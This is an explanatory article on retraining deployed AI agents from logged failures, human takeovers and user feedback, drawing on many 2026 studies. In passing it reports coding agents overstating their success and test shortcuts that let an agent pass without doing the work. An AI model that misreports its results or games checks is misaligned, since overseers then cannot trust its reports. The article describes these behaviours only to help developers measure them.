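# Retraining deployed AI agents on their weaknesses: how failures, demonstrations and human takeovers become training data

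## What does it mean for a deployed agent to collect its own training data?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a user's request by taking a series of actions, such as clicks, searches or edits to code. Once a developer has released an agent, each request leaves a record of what the agent saw, what it did and sometimes how the user reacted. To improve the next version, the developer can search those records for requests that went wrong, gather examples of how to handle them properly, train the agent on those examples and release it again. The agent "collects its own training data" in the sense that its use after release, and above all its failures, determine what the next version learns from, though people may still do much of the gathering.

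Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, described this process using the example of a virtual assistant that chats with a user and acts for them through other software. It answers questions by searching the web, finds and buys products, hails a cab, and recommends music. To do all this, it has to hold a conversation and navigate any website. Jiang and colleagues argue that AI research had concentrated on how models learn from data and had neglected which data to collect.

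### How the assistant learns before release

At each step the assistant observes something (a web page, a message from the user) and picks an action. The *policy* is the rule it uses to pick, which is encoded in the model's weights, its many adjustable numbers. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of observations and actions in one task, for instance from the first search page to the order confirmation.

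Developers change the policy in two main ways. In supervised learning, they supply examples that pair an input with the right output, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are close to those in the examples. For a web agent, the input might be a page and the user's request, and the output might be the click an expert made on that page. A *demonstration* is a whole trajectory in which an expert carries out the task correctly.

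Reinforcement learning does without the right answers. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and the algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely in future. Formally, it adjusts the weights θ to maximize the expected sum of rewards over a task,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where π is the policy, r is the reward at step t, and γ, a number no greater than one, makes later rewards count for less when it is below one. Supervised learning therefore needs somebody who knows what to do. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score what happened, but the agent has to stumble on good actions before the algorithm can reinforce them.

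For the assistant, Jiang and colleagues suggest starting with both. It would learn conversation from a large body of dialogue between real people, with human feedback to encourage friendly and helpful replies. It would learn to navigate from trajectories that simple hand-written programs produce on common tasks, and from reinforcement learning in a simulator made of imitation websites.

### One retraining cycle

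Suppose the assistant is now released, and many users ask it to order from the same online pharmacy. The pharmacy's checkout page has a delivery calendar that the assistant cannot operate. The developer does not know this yet.

The developer first flags poor interactions. It cannot directly observe that the assistant did badly, so it relies on a *failure proxy*, a measurable signal that stands in for poor performance. Jiang and colleagues mention one such signal, whether users engaged with what the assistant showed them. The flagged interactions include the failed pharmacy orders, along with some orders that users dropped because they had changed their minds.

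Next the developer looks for what the flagged interactions have in common. Jiang and colleagues suggest looking for websites where navigation commonly fails and clusters of similar requests with low engagement. The pharmacy is one such weak area, and once the developer has found it, they can concentrate data collection there. Crowd workers can record demonstrations of an order. Automatic crawlers can search for relevant conversations or online videos of somebody performing the task. The developer can also have a person take over whenever the assistant's predictions become highly uncertain, and store what that person does. Such a *takeover* provides a correct way through the calendar from the point where the assistant got stuck.

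The developer then retrains the assistant on the new material. It can also add the pharmacy's pages to the simulator for the assistant to practise on, or train a generative model on the real data to produce more examples. After releasing the new version to users, the developer repeats the cycle, prioritising different failures.

Jiang and colleagues go straight from retraining to the next round, and a developer would be unwise to copy them in this. Practice on pharmacy calendars might damage the assistant's ability to book a cab. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey concerned with robots, puts a test between training and release. Leaving aside its terms for the simulator, one round looks like this:

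$$\mathcal{D}_{k+1} = \mathcal{D}_k \cup \text{Curate}(\text{Collect}(\pi_k)), \qquad \pi_{k+1} = \text{Accept}(\tilde{\pi}, \pi_k; \mathcal{E})$$

Here D is the training data accumulated by round k, and π is the current policy. The developer runs the current policy to collect new data, cleans it and adds it to D. Training on the enlarged D produces a candidate policy, written with a tilde. The candidate replaces the current policy only if it passes a comparison with it on a held-out test set E. No training data comes from the conditions under which the developer collected E.

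A developer can run much of this cycle without any public users. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate phones, desktops and websites, describes a loop that runs from task design through training and evaluation to error analysis. AI agents carry out these stages while people oversee them and step in where needed. The tasks can be synthetic, set in application states that the AI agents construct. Deployment shows what people actually ask for and on which sites, which the developer would otherwise have to guess.

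### Where the data come from, and how the developer chooses them

Jiang and colleagues use the term *online collection* for gathering training data from the model's own interactions in deployment. *Offline collection* gathers data through a separate process, such as a web crawl or a paid recording session. It can be costly, and the data reflect the biases of the people who decide what to gather. Online data are a by-product of use, but the agent's own behaviour shapes them, so retraining on them can entrench errors the agent already makes (the bootstrap problem).

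Either sort of collection can be active or passive. Active collection means looking for the data from which the current model would learn most. Jiang and colleagues give a formula for this, which favours tasks that still have much to teach the model, differ from one another, and stay close to tasks people care about. "Passive" here covers all other collection, in which the developer takes the data that comes in or is easy to get, regardless of the model's current weaknesses.

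The code editor Cursor is a deployed example of passive online collection. Its Tab model predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day and that they train it on which suggestions users accept and reject. Their method needs *on-policy data*, which is data produced by the version of the model being trained, so they release new versions frequently throughout the day. The model learns from its failures because rejected suggestions lower the reward, but Jackson and colleagues describe no step for finding the kinds of code Tab handles badly and collecting more examples of them. The assistant's developer, by contrast, collects online and actively when it searches the day's interactions and keeps the ones that went wrong.

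Most large language models begin with passive offline collection, in which a crawler gathers text from the public web before there is a model whose weaknesses could guide it. As an example of active offline collection, Jiang and colleagues imagine a developer who finds that the assistant is poor at song lyrics and sends out a crawler to build a comprehensive collection of them. *CUA-Master* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate computers. It uses the remaining limitations of each version of the agent to direct the search for new material toward workflows that the existing data underrepresent and toward harder tasks.

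Takeovers fit awkwardly into this scheme. Jiang and colleagues classify them as active offline collection because a person supplies the actions. But a takeover happens during use, on a page the agent reached by its own choices, and in that respect the data are online.

### Active learning, prioritized training and memory

Active collection is easily confused with active learning, an older technique in which the developer already has examples without answers and decides which ones are worth paying an expert to label. For example, a developer with 10,000 recorded page views and money for 500 labels might choose the 500 for which the model's predictions are least certain.

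Prioritized training concerns how often the model sees each piece of data already in the store. Prioritized experience replay, a method from reinforcement learning, replays some stored experiences more often than others because they have more to teach. (Jiang and colleagues treat active learning as one form of prioritized training. The two involve different decisions, one about labels and one about repetition, and it is useful to keep them apart.)

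Both techniques work only with data that has already been collected. If that data contains nothing from the pharmacy's website, no choice of labels or replay schedule will add the site's delivery calendar. Jiang and colleagues conclude that active collection has to come before any prioritized training. They describe the process as two nested loops, with an outer loop that brings in new data and an inner loop that makes the best use of existing data. The same limit applies to exploration in the usual reinforcement learning sense, where an agent tries unfamiliar actions inside a simulator. Even if the agent explores the imitation websites completely, it will not find a page that their designers left out.

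An agent can also improve with use without any change to its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026) distinguishes changes to a model's weights from changes to the state stored around it, such as notes on past tasks or saved procedures. An assistant might write itself a note about the pharmacy's calendar and read it before the next order. Retraining instead changes the weights, and the developer can then give the updated model to every user at once.

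### Why a fixed dataset or simulator falls short

Jiang and colleagues argue that a developer cannot avoid the loop by gathering one very large dataset, or building one very good simulator, before release. Any finite dataset is incomplete and becomes outdated as the world changes. A simulator has the same defects because it can only produce the situations its designers built into it.

This was an argument from principle when they wrote, but Ishmam and Marino (2026) have since tested part of it in *TimeWarp*. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs modelled on different eras of the web, with the same tasks and underlying content throughout. After training on recordings from the oldest design alone, a small open model (Qwen-3 4B) completed 23.0% of tasks on that design. Its success rate fell steadily over the next four designs, to 9.7% on the fifth, which imitates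 today's websites. The model had completed 18.8% of tasks on the fifth design without this training, so training on the oldest design had made it worse there.

Training on the first five designs together raised the score on the sixth, which the model had never seen, from 23.0% to 29.7%. Five designs presumably also meant more recordings, so variety may not explain the whole gain. The models were also small, and larger ones may cope better with a redesign. Still, the drop from 18.8% to 9.7% is hard to explain by a shortage of examples alone, and a developer with a frozen dataset would not notice that kind of damage until users complained.

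Evidence from real websites suggests that web tasks go out of date gradually rather than all at once. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of web tasks had expired within a year. In *WebFovea* (2026), a study of an agent on live websites, the stored answers to 13 of 100 tasks no longer matched the site or used a different definition of the quantity being measured. These figures come from test tasks, but demonstrations age in the same way. Most of a dataset will still be valid after a year, but the developer cannot tell in advance which part will not.

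*WebForge* also notes that controlled test sites lack the pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays of real websites, and so overstate how robust an agent is. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) adds that simulated sites offer few designs and a narrow range of interactions, and reports growing concern about how well agents trained on them will do elsewhere. Simulators are still useful because an agent can practise in them very quickly, and its mistakes don't place real orders. Jiang and colleagues propose keeping the simulator and continuing to add to it from real use.

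### From proposal to deployed agents

The 2022 paper was a proposal without experiments, and it acknowledges having no specific solution to the problem of choosing what to collect. The journal version, *General intelligence requires rethinking exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2023), adds a discussion of the risks of learning from live users but does not test the cycle. Later evidence is needed to judge whether the cycle works, and how well.

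Assistants of this kind already exist. OpenAI launched its Dots agents for Pro subscribers in September 2026 and extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot can watch for apartments across several websites, or notice that the price of a recent purchase has dropped and start a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can now sign in to websites. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that the limited first release would help the company and its users learn how people use the feature.

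Deployed agents produce the records needed to retrain them. OpenAI keeps the chats, browsing history and screenshots from its ChatGPT agent until the user deletes them, and it can train its models on users' data unless they opt out. But permission to train on such records does not provide a system that searches them for weaknesses, and some of the most useful records may never exist. Users of Operator, an earlier web agent, could take control of the browser, but OpenAI states that the agent did not collect or screenshot what they entered while in control. A developer with that policy would have to get corrections from others, such as paid experts.

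## How can a developer tell which interactions went badly?

Nobody can read thousands of interactions a day to find the ones that went badly, so the developer has to rely on indirect signs of failure. Each sign misses some failures and flags some interactions that went well, and both kinds of error carry over into the training data.

### Signals from users

The most direct proxy is a user rating, such as a thumbs-down on the finished task. A user may press it because a pharmacy order failed, or because the right medicine arrived but the price seemed too high. Ratings are also optional, so this method misses any failure that the user doesn't rate. Nor does a good rating prove that the agent did good work. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied the praise that people write to chatbots and found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic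 than randomly chosen requests. Some users were praising a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

Developers can use what users accept and reject to help identify bad interactions, without asking for feedback. Users of Cursor's Tab accept or reject each edit it suggests, and users of a shopping assistant confirm or cancel purchases. But users sometimes accept a wrong suggestion because they overlooked the mistake, or reject a good one because they changed their minds.

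Users also reverse their decisions later, so developers can learn more by following the agent's work for longer. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source programmers worked with coding agents such as Claude Code, and compared the lines the agent wrote with what the programmer finally committed (saved to the project's permanent history). Of the agent's lines, 59.4% survived, users deleted about 30%, and the agent or the user rewrote the rest. In 92 of the 100 deletions the researchers checked by hand, the deleted code had not reappeared in the commit in any form. Deletion is therefore a good sign that the user did without the code, though they may have deleted it because it was only an experiment.

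Code survival is harder to interpret. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the agent and the programmer shared the writing. But the commits written almost entirely by the agent also introduced more security vulnerabilities, 0.47 per 1,000 lines compared with 0.15 for the shared commits, according to an automatic scanner. Baumann and colleagues note that more lines may have survived because users checked them less carefully. A developer who rewarded survival could therefore end up rewarding the code that people had inspected least.

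Complaints and rephrased requests carry more information because users often explain what was wrong. In *SWE-chat*, users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, meaning they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Two people who labelled messages separately agreed on whether a message was pushback in 85 of 90 cases, but the model that labelled the whole dataset matched the human answer only 79% of the time. Pushback is also a poor sign that the whole session failed, since a second model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more on a 100-point scale of success. Many users had a fixed goal and kept refining how the agent carried it out, and some changed their requirements halfway through.

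Some rephrased requests don't look like complaints. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a model classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages the user tried again and gave some feedback, in 4.8% they repeated the request without comment, and in 1.25% they expressed satisfaction. Another 40.4% were classified as new requests, but this category included requests that the user had substantially reworded, so a user who gave up on one wording and started afresh would be counted as making a new request.

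A complaint may also arrive long after the mistake. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. Half of the runs contained the decisive error by step 7, but the first visible sign of failure came only around step 16. If the pharmacy customer complains when the parcel fails to arrive, the developer still has to trace the problem back to the delivery calendar. A user who interrupts the agent or takes over from it gives an earlier signal.

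Other users leave, and the log shows an unfinished task, such as a full basket and no order. Treating unfinished tasks as failures identifies people who gave up in frustration, but it also includes people who were only comparing prices and misses those who completed an order after five failed attempts. Leaving is an even weaker sign of failure when the user asked a question, because satisfied users also close the window.

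### Signals from staff, automatic checks and other models

In customer support and office work, an employee may correct the agent's draft before sending it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists such edits, customers' acceptance and compliance checks among the feedback that deployments already produce. An edit shows the developer where the draft was wrong and what should replace it. But a developer who relies on edits will miss errors that the employee also overlooked, and will wrongly flag drafts that the employee changed only to suit their own taste.

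An automatic check tests the result itself, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether an order number exists. A check that looks only for an order number will miss an order for the wrong date, and it will flag a correct refusal to buy an out-of-stock item. Tablan and colleagues used a stricter check in their experiments, comparing the final state of a simulated bank's database with a correct state prepared in advance. A developer has no correct state prepared for a request that a user has just made up.

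The same experiments compared pass-or-fail feedback with corrections. An agent attempted 97 banking tasks four times each, and after every attempt it wrote what it had learned into an external memory. Its average success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without the memory when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The model's weights never changed, the feedback contained no errors, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The agent also repeated the same tasks, so a correction nearly gave it the answer. Developers can still reasonably expect an edit to be more useful than a thumbs-down.

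A developer can also have another model judge each trajectory. This covers every interaction, including those where the user didn't react, but the judge may miss the same errors as the agent. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and had models repair them with and without a simulated user's complaint. For the cases where only the repair made with the complaint had worked, they asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which repair was better. It chose the correct one 80.9% of the time when a small model had made the repairs, but only 54.6% of the time when the repairs came from a model closer to it in ability. The judge often failed to recognize the errors that the more capable model could not find alone.

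Human review catches some of an AI judge's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.5 mark the points in coding sessions where someone should have stepped in, and human auditors rejected 25.3% of the marked points.

Developers can also use a model's estimate to decide when to ask users for feedback. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system of this kind, a chatbot that learned to estimate how satisfied its conversation partner was. When the estimate fell below a threshold, 0.5 in the experiments, the chatbot asked for feedback and stored the reply as a new training example. Raising the threshold makes it ask more often. Using a threshold spares most users the question, but the chatbot never asks those who seem satisfied, even if its answer was wrong.

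### How many flagged interactions are real failures?

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 interactions, 1,000 of which go badly, and the developer flags every interaction in which the user sent a dissatisfied message. If this catches 60% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the interactions that went well, the developer will have flagged 600 failures and 900 good interactions. Only 40% of the flagged interactions are real failures, and the developer has missed another 400 failures.

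In general, if a share *b* of interactions go badly, and the proxy flags a share *s* of the failures and a share *f* of the successes, the chance that a flagged interaction is a real failure is

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.4.$$

The developer could add a second signal, a model judge that catches half of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the successes. For now, we assume that its errors are unrelated to the first signal's. The developer can keep the interactions that both signals flag, or those that either one flags. Alternatively, a person can review the original 1,500. The last row of the table is for a reviewer who is right nine times out of ten.

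| What the developer keeps | Interactions kept | Real failures among them | Share that are real | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the message | 1,500 | 600 | 40% | 400 |
| Flagged by both signals | 345 | 300 | 87% | 700 |
| Flagged by either signal | 2,105 | 800 | 38% | 200 |
| Flagged by the message and confirmed by a reviewer | 630 | 540 | 86% | 460 |

If each flagged case leads to an expensive expert demonstration, requiring both signals saves money. If the developer is still looking for unknown weaknesses, it makes more sense to keep every case that either signal flags and accept the false alarms. In practice, the second signal will probably add less than the table suggests, because the judge may well miss the same failures that the user misses.

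To estimate how many failures the proxy missed, someone has to read a random sample of the 8,500 interactions it didn't flag. About 4.7% of those are failures, so a sample of 500 should contain around 24, which is enough for the developer to estimate the total. If the developer reviewed only flagged interactions, the 60% in this example would be a guess.

The same proxy also becomes less useful as the agent improves, even if its error rates stay the same. If only 200 of the 10,000 interactions go badly, it flags 120 real failures and 980 successes, so only 11% of the flagged interactions are usable as examples of failure.

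### Silent failures

In a silent failure, the user accepts incorrect work and gives no sign of a problem. Suppose a user asks for 20 mg tablets and the assistant orders 10 mg. The user glances at the confirmation page and closes the window. The user has accepted the order without complaint, and a check for an order number passes. The developer could find the mistake only by comparing the order with the original request.

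In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how often conversations fail without the user showing it. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and it flagged some kind of failure in 62,557. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these, the failure was visible in 12%, and 9% were mixed. Most often, the conversation stopped abruptly. In other cases, the chatbot gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it, or it gave a plausible answer to a question the user didn't mean.

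The 79% probably overstates the problem for an agent that works with its user over several turns. In 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, so there was no later message that could contain a complaint. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. The labels also come from models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of cases, but both could be wrong, and the study does not report how often people would have agreed with them.

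Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the same opening requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. No user saw these new answers, so the finding about invisible failures is weak evidence of how today's users would react. But even if only half of all failures were invisible, that would be a large share to miss.

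Agents make the problem harder because they do more between user messages. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of agent failures, describes how an agent can carry a mistaken understanding of the situation through several later actions. Agents can also misreport their results. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis that found coding agents overstated their success in 1.8% of *SWE-chat* sessions.

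A developer who treats every unflagged interaction as a success may train the next version to imitate failures that nobody noticed. To reduce this risk, the developer can check a random sample of unflagged interactions, or wait for later evidence, such as a returned parcel, before using an interaction as a good example.

### Does users' feedback improve a model?

A developer has to find complaints before training on them. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations for whether it contained feedback. Two of them reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini found only 35.9% of the feedback, and 61.1% of what it flagged was feedback. GPT-4o-mini is an older, small model, and *SWE-chat* suggests that newer ones do better.

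The researchers then tested whether the feedback was useful for training. They gathered 20,000 conversations in which users had expressed dissatisfaction and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers that took the complaints into account. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini also answered a random set of requests from scratch. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set of answers, using conversations from two sources. Training on the complaint-based answers gave better results in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but worse results in all four on WildBench, whose requests are longer and more complex. In the most extreme case, Mistral scored 31.8 on WildBench after training on the complaint-based answers and 56.2 after training on the answers to random requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to infer users' unspoken wishes may follow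 explicit instructions less closely.

Jin and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, got better results by filtering their training data. They had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite its answers in response to users' complaints, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. Without a filter, the training added 2.5 points on a test built from real users' conversations and 3.3 on standard tests. The gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points when a second model first removed poor requests and any rewrites that were no better than the original answers.

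In a control experiment, the model rewrote its answers without seeing the complaints. It did almost as well on the standard tests, scoring 34.7 on AlpacaEval, against 35.2 with the complaints, and 50.0 on Arena-Hard, against 51.2. The gap was larger on the test built from users' conversations, where it scored 46.3 without the complaints and 52.0 with them. The wording of a complaint thus seems to help mainly with what particular users want, and much of the general gain is available without it.

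Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid rewriting altogether. They ask how likely the model would have been to write each word of its answer if it had already seen the user's next message. For a request *x*, an answer *y* and a follow-up message *o*, the signal for the *i*-th token, a word or part of one, is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

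where π is the model's probability and y with the subscript <i stands for the part of the answer already written. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and objects. The surplus words become less likely once the model has seen the objection, so their signal is negative and training makes them rarer. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing from it.

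Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback raised its AlpacaEval score from 49.3 to 51.9 and its score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts from 14.0 to 15.5. Training it on 14,000 randomly drawn conversations raised the AlpacaEval score only to 50.7 and lowered the Arena-Hard score to 13.4. These effects are small, but like the results of Jin and colleagues, they suggest that choosing which conversations to train on helps.

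Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback is useful, contrary to the view that it is too noisy. They took 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction from real conversations and had models revise the answers. A large model fixed 70% of the problems without seeing the feedback and 89% with it, while a small model went from 26% to 53%. In their experiment with planted errors, even a bare statement that the answer was wrong, which is all a thumbs-down provides, raised the small model's success from 49.2% to 59.5%. They argue that earlier studies underrated feedback because the models that scored the results failed to recognize the corrected answers.

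That may explain part of the disappointing WildBench result, since Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to score it. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers without training a model. On the real conversations, their automatic measure of whether a problem was fixed also agreed poorly with human judgement (kappa 0.24). They first had to discard feedback that would not have applied to other users asking the same thing, which left only 47.9% of it. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan, that feedback doesn't apply to everyone who asks for a pasta recipe.

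All three training experiments used conversations in which users were reacting to answers from older models, not from the model being trained, and all three studied chatbots rather than agents. Their results support using complaints to find failures and then filtering carefully, but they give little support for training on every dissatisfied message as it comes in.

### Who is missing from the logs?

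Even a perfect reading of the logs would miss people who don't appear in them or don't react, and inexperienced users react least. According to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 85.6% of the failures that the least fluent users met were invisible, compared with 22.1% for highly fluent users. If each group met 1,000 failures, a developer relying on visible signs would find about 780 from the highly fluent users and 140 from the least fluent. The developer would then collect demonstrations for the highly fluent users' problems, and might conclude that the least fluent users had few.

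A few talkative users also can't represent the rest. Jin and colleagues trained one model on conversations from 1,268 people and another on about the same amount of data from ten. The model trained on more people did better on the test built from users' conversations.

Training data also leaves out people who don't consent to its use. OpenAI, for example, lets users opt out of training. Those who do may well be the ones who give an agent the most sensitive tasks, such as medical bookings or tax forms, and if so, the remaining logs underrepresent those tasks. Business contracts can have a larger effect. If a contract bars training on a company's data, the developer can't use anything that company's employees do with the agent, including work in internal software that the public never uses.

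Requiring users' consent can make a dataset much narrower. *SWE-chat* covers only programmers who installed a particular logging tool and shared their sessions publicly, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own project. It contains no private company code, and Baumann and colleagues point out that agents might do worse on a company's undocumented old programs or better on its well-organized ones.

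Sessions can also go missing because they failed. The tool shares a session only if the programmer commits some work, so if the programmer discards everything the agent did, the record may never reach the dataset. The recorded sessions had an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and scored zero, the true average would be 58.6.

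A developer can partly correct for uneven feedback by giving more weight to complaints from groups that rarely complain, such as beginners. This works only if the beginners who complain have the same problems as those who stay silent, and it can't help with a group that left no data. For those users the developer has to collect new data, for instance by paying beginners to try the assistant while somebody watches, or by agreeing with a business customer on a test that uses its internal software.

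## How are the agent's weak areas found?

A developer with a list of flagged failures needs to know what caused each one before deciding what data to collect. Suppose 40 of this week's flagged interactions are abandoned pharmacy orders. Some users changed their minds, some found the site down, and the rest gave up when the agent got stuck on the delivery calendar. Only the calendar failures call for demonstrations. To identify a weak area from individual failures, the developer has to find where each run went wrong, describe the cause, group the failures, and test the suspected weakness on new tasks.

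### Finding the first wrong action

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting with a manual review. Someone reads the twenty most recent failed runs from beginning to end and labels each with only the first failure that materially changed its path to success. This also shows whether the logs are detailed enough. If the reader can't tell, for example, which page the agent was on when it picked a delivery date, the developer has to record more before anyone labels a larger batch. The reader then reviews about a hundred varied runs and sorts the notes into five to ten classes.

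Models can look for the decisive error on a larger scale, but not yet reliably. *FALAT* (2026) defines this error as the one whose correction would have rescued the result. On a set of hand-crafted trajectories, its method picked the exact step 29.1% of the time, compared with 17.0% for an earlier method. *DeFA* (2026), a newer method, led seven others on the same benchmark by 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points. Labels for single steps are costly and often ambiguous, and may require expert knowledge of the task, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). For now, a model's choice of step is best treated as a suggestion for a human reader.

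Comparing a failed run with a successful run of the same task gives firmer evidence. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten imitation websites that record what each action accomplished, such as searching or opening an item's page. This let them line up two runs and find the last state they shared. When a run then took a wrong turn, the most common first mistake for all six agents was opening the wrong item. Other runs failed because the agent finished too early, usually without opening enough items or looking at other pages. Developers can't replay a customer's live order this way, but they can run similar requests repeatedly in a simulator.

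### Grouping failures by cause and by website

Runs that end the same way may need different repairs. *Self-Harness* (2026) gives the example of two runs that both time out, but because the agent did different things in each. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model describe each failure in four parts: the wrong or missing action, the point in the task, the condition that triggered it, and the correction. For the pharmacy, the description might be that the agent typed a date at checkout, where the calendar accepts only clicks, and should have clicked on the day.

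Their system converts these descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It links similar failures and asks a model about the uncertain pairs. Links alone would group unrelated failures, because one failure may resemble a second, which resembles a third that is unlike the first. The system therefore splits any group whose members are not clearly more similar to one another than to failures outside it. When the researchers removed this check, the number of groups fell from 505 to 23, and one group contained 650 of the 961 failures.

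Grouping failures by cause gave much more detail than labelling them by outcome. The 264 failures that a simpler scheme labelled "incomplete" fell into 163 groups, including agents that planned without acting and agents that stopped before saving a file. But the groups averaged fewer than two failures each, which is little evidence to justify paying for demonstrations. A developer may have to accept broader groups or wait for more failures.

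Grouping by website or type of request is easier, since the log already contains the address and the request. Chung and colleagues report success by type of site. OpenAI's computer-using agent, running on GPT-5.4, completed 91.1% of tasks on the jobs site but only 66.7% on the housing site. Anthropic's agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 93.3% on the chat site and 77.8% on the question-and-answer site. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures are no longer good estimates of what agents can do, but they show that an overall score can hide large differences between sites.

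A score for one site can conceal differences too. On the question-and-answer site, Anthropic's agent used navigation where the task needed it 30 percentage points more often than OpenAI's, but opened items' pages 6.7 points less often. A developer who simply collected more recordings from that site might include few in which an expert opens and compares items. (The researchers measured whether an agent used a skill at all, not whether it used it well.)

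Counting errors by site can also exaggerate a weakness. *WebXSkill* (2026) found that an agent's success rate in executing learned procedures ranged from 96% on a shopping site to 52% on a content-management site. The most common error on the content-management site was a failed final click meant to close a menu, but 80% of the affected tasks still succeeded.

Some failures have causes outside the agent. In *WebFovea*, 16 of 100 test tasks involved sites that the researchers' network couldn't reach. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark that tests online shops instead of agents, points out that a failure on a live site may come from the agent's limits, the site's restrictions or information missing from the site. If a site blocks automated visitors, training the agent on human demonstrations will not get it past the block.

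### Does the same weakness appear on new tasks?

An explanation of a single failure is only a guess, so Huang and colleagues test each explanation on "sibling" tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, data or file format. For a failure on a calendar that accepts only clicks, siblings might include booking a dentist and reserving a hotel room, both with the same kind of calendar. They count a failure as recurring behaviour if they have tested at least three siblings and the same error appears in at least two thirds of them.

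Of the 119 explanations tested, 25 had fewer than three sibling tasks, which was too few to judge them. Among the other 94, the error met the two-thirds standard for 20, recurred less often for 26, and appeared in none of the siblings for 48. About half of the 94 therefore had no support on new tasks. Some of those were probably wrong, and others may have been right about a difficulty peculiar to one task.

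Faulty tests are another danger. Over 1,451 rounds of building tests, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates, and a model that reviewed the rest rejected 638 more. In 565 rounds, the model found a shortcut that would have let an agent pass without doing the intended work. Without this review, test results would sometimes reflect defects in the tests rather than the agent's ability.

*DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent's failures resembled later ones. The agent attempted 500 tasks from Formula, a benchmark of financial reasoning, and failed 142 of them when checked against the correct answers. Of these, 115 (81%) resembled at least one later failure, 73 resembled at least five, and 17 resembled at least twenty. Similar failures kept appearing even though the agent wrote lessons into a playbook as it worked, with its weights unchanged.

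This result looks more encouraging for grouping failures than the *ProbeAgent* results, but the standard is looser. Nguyen and colleagues counted two failures as similar when the embeddings of their descriptions had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. All the tasks also came from one narrow benchmark, so many descriptions would share vocabulary. But failures late in the run had few later tasks to match, which lowers the figure. A developer can reasonably expect many failures to resemble others, but shouldn't trust the first description of what they share.

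### Pioneer Agent, a system that automates the process

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Fastino Labs that uses logged failures to retrain small language models with one job, such as sorting customers' requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 directs the process. The system starts from a log that contains each input, the model's answer, a pass or fail verdict, the reason for the verdict and a corrected answer, so it needs a reliable judge before it can begin.

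The system first groups the failures and labels each group "fixable" or "external". External causes include a badly written prompt, a mismatch in the expected format, and requests that are truly ambiguous. For each fixable group, the system writes new inputs, called probes, to test whether the deployed model has the suspected weakness. If the model seems to confuse two labels, the probes are requests near the boundary between them. If long inputs seem to cause trouble, the system lengthens short inputs that the model handled correctly until the model fails. The system also adds the probes that the model fails to the training data.

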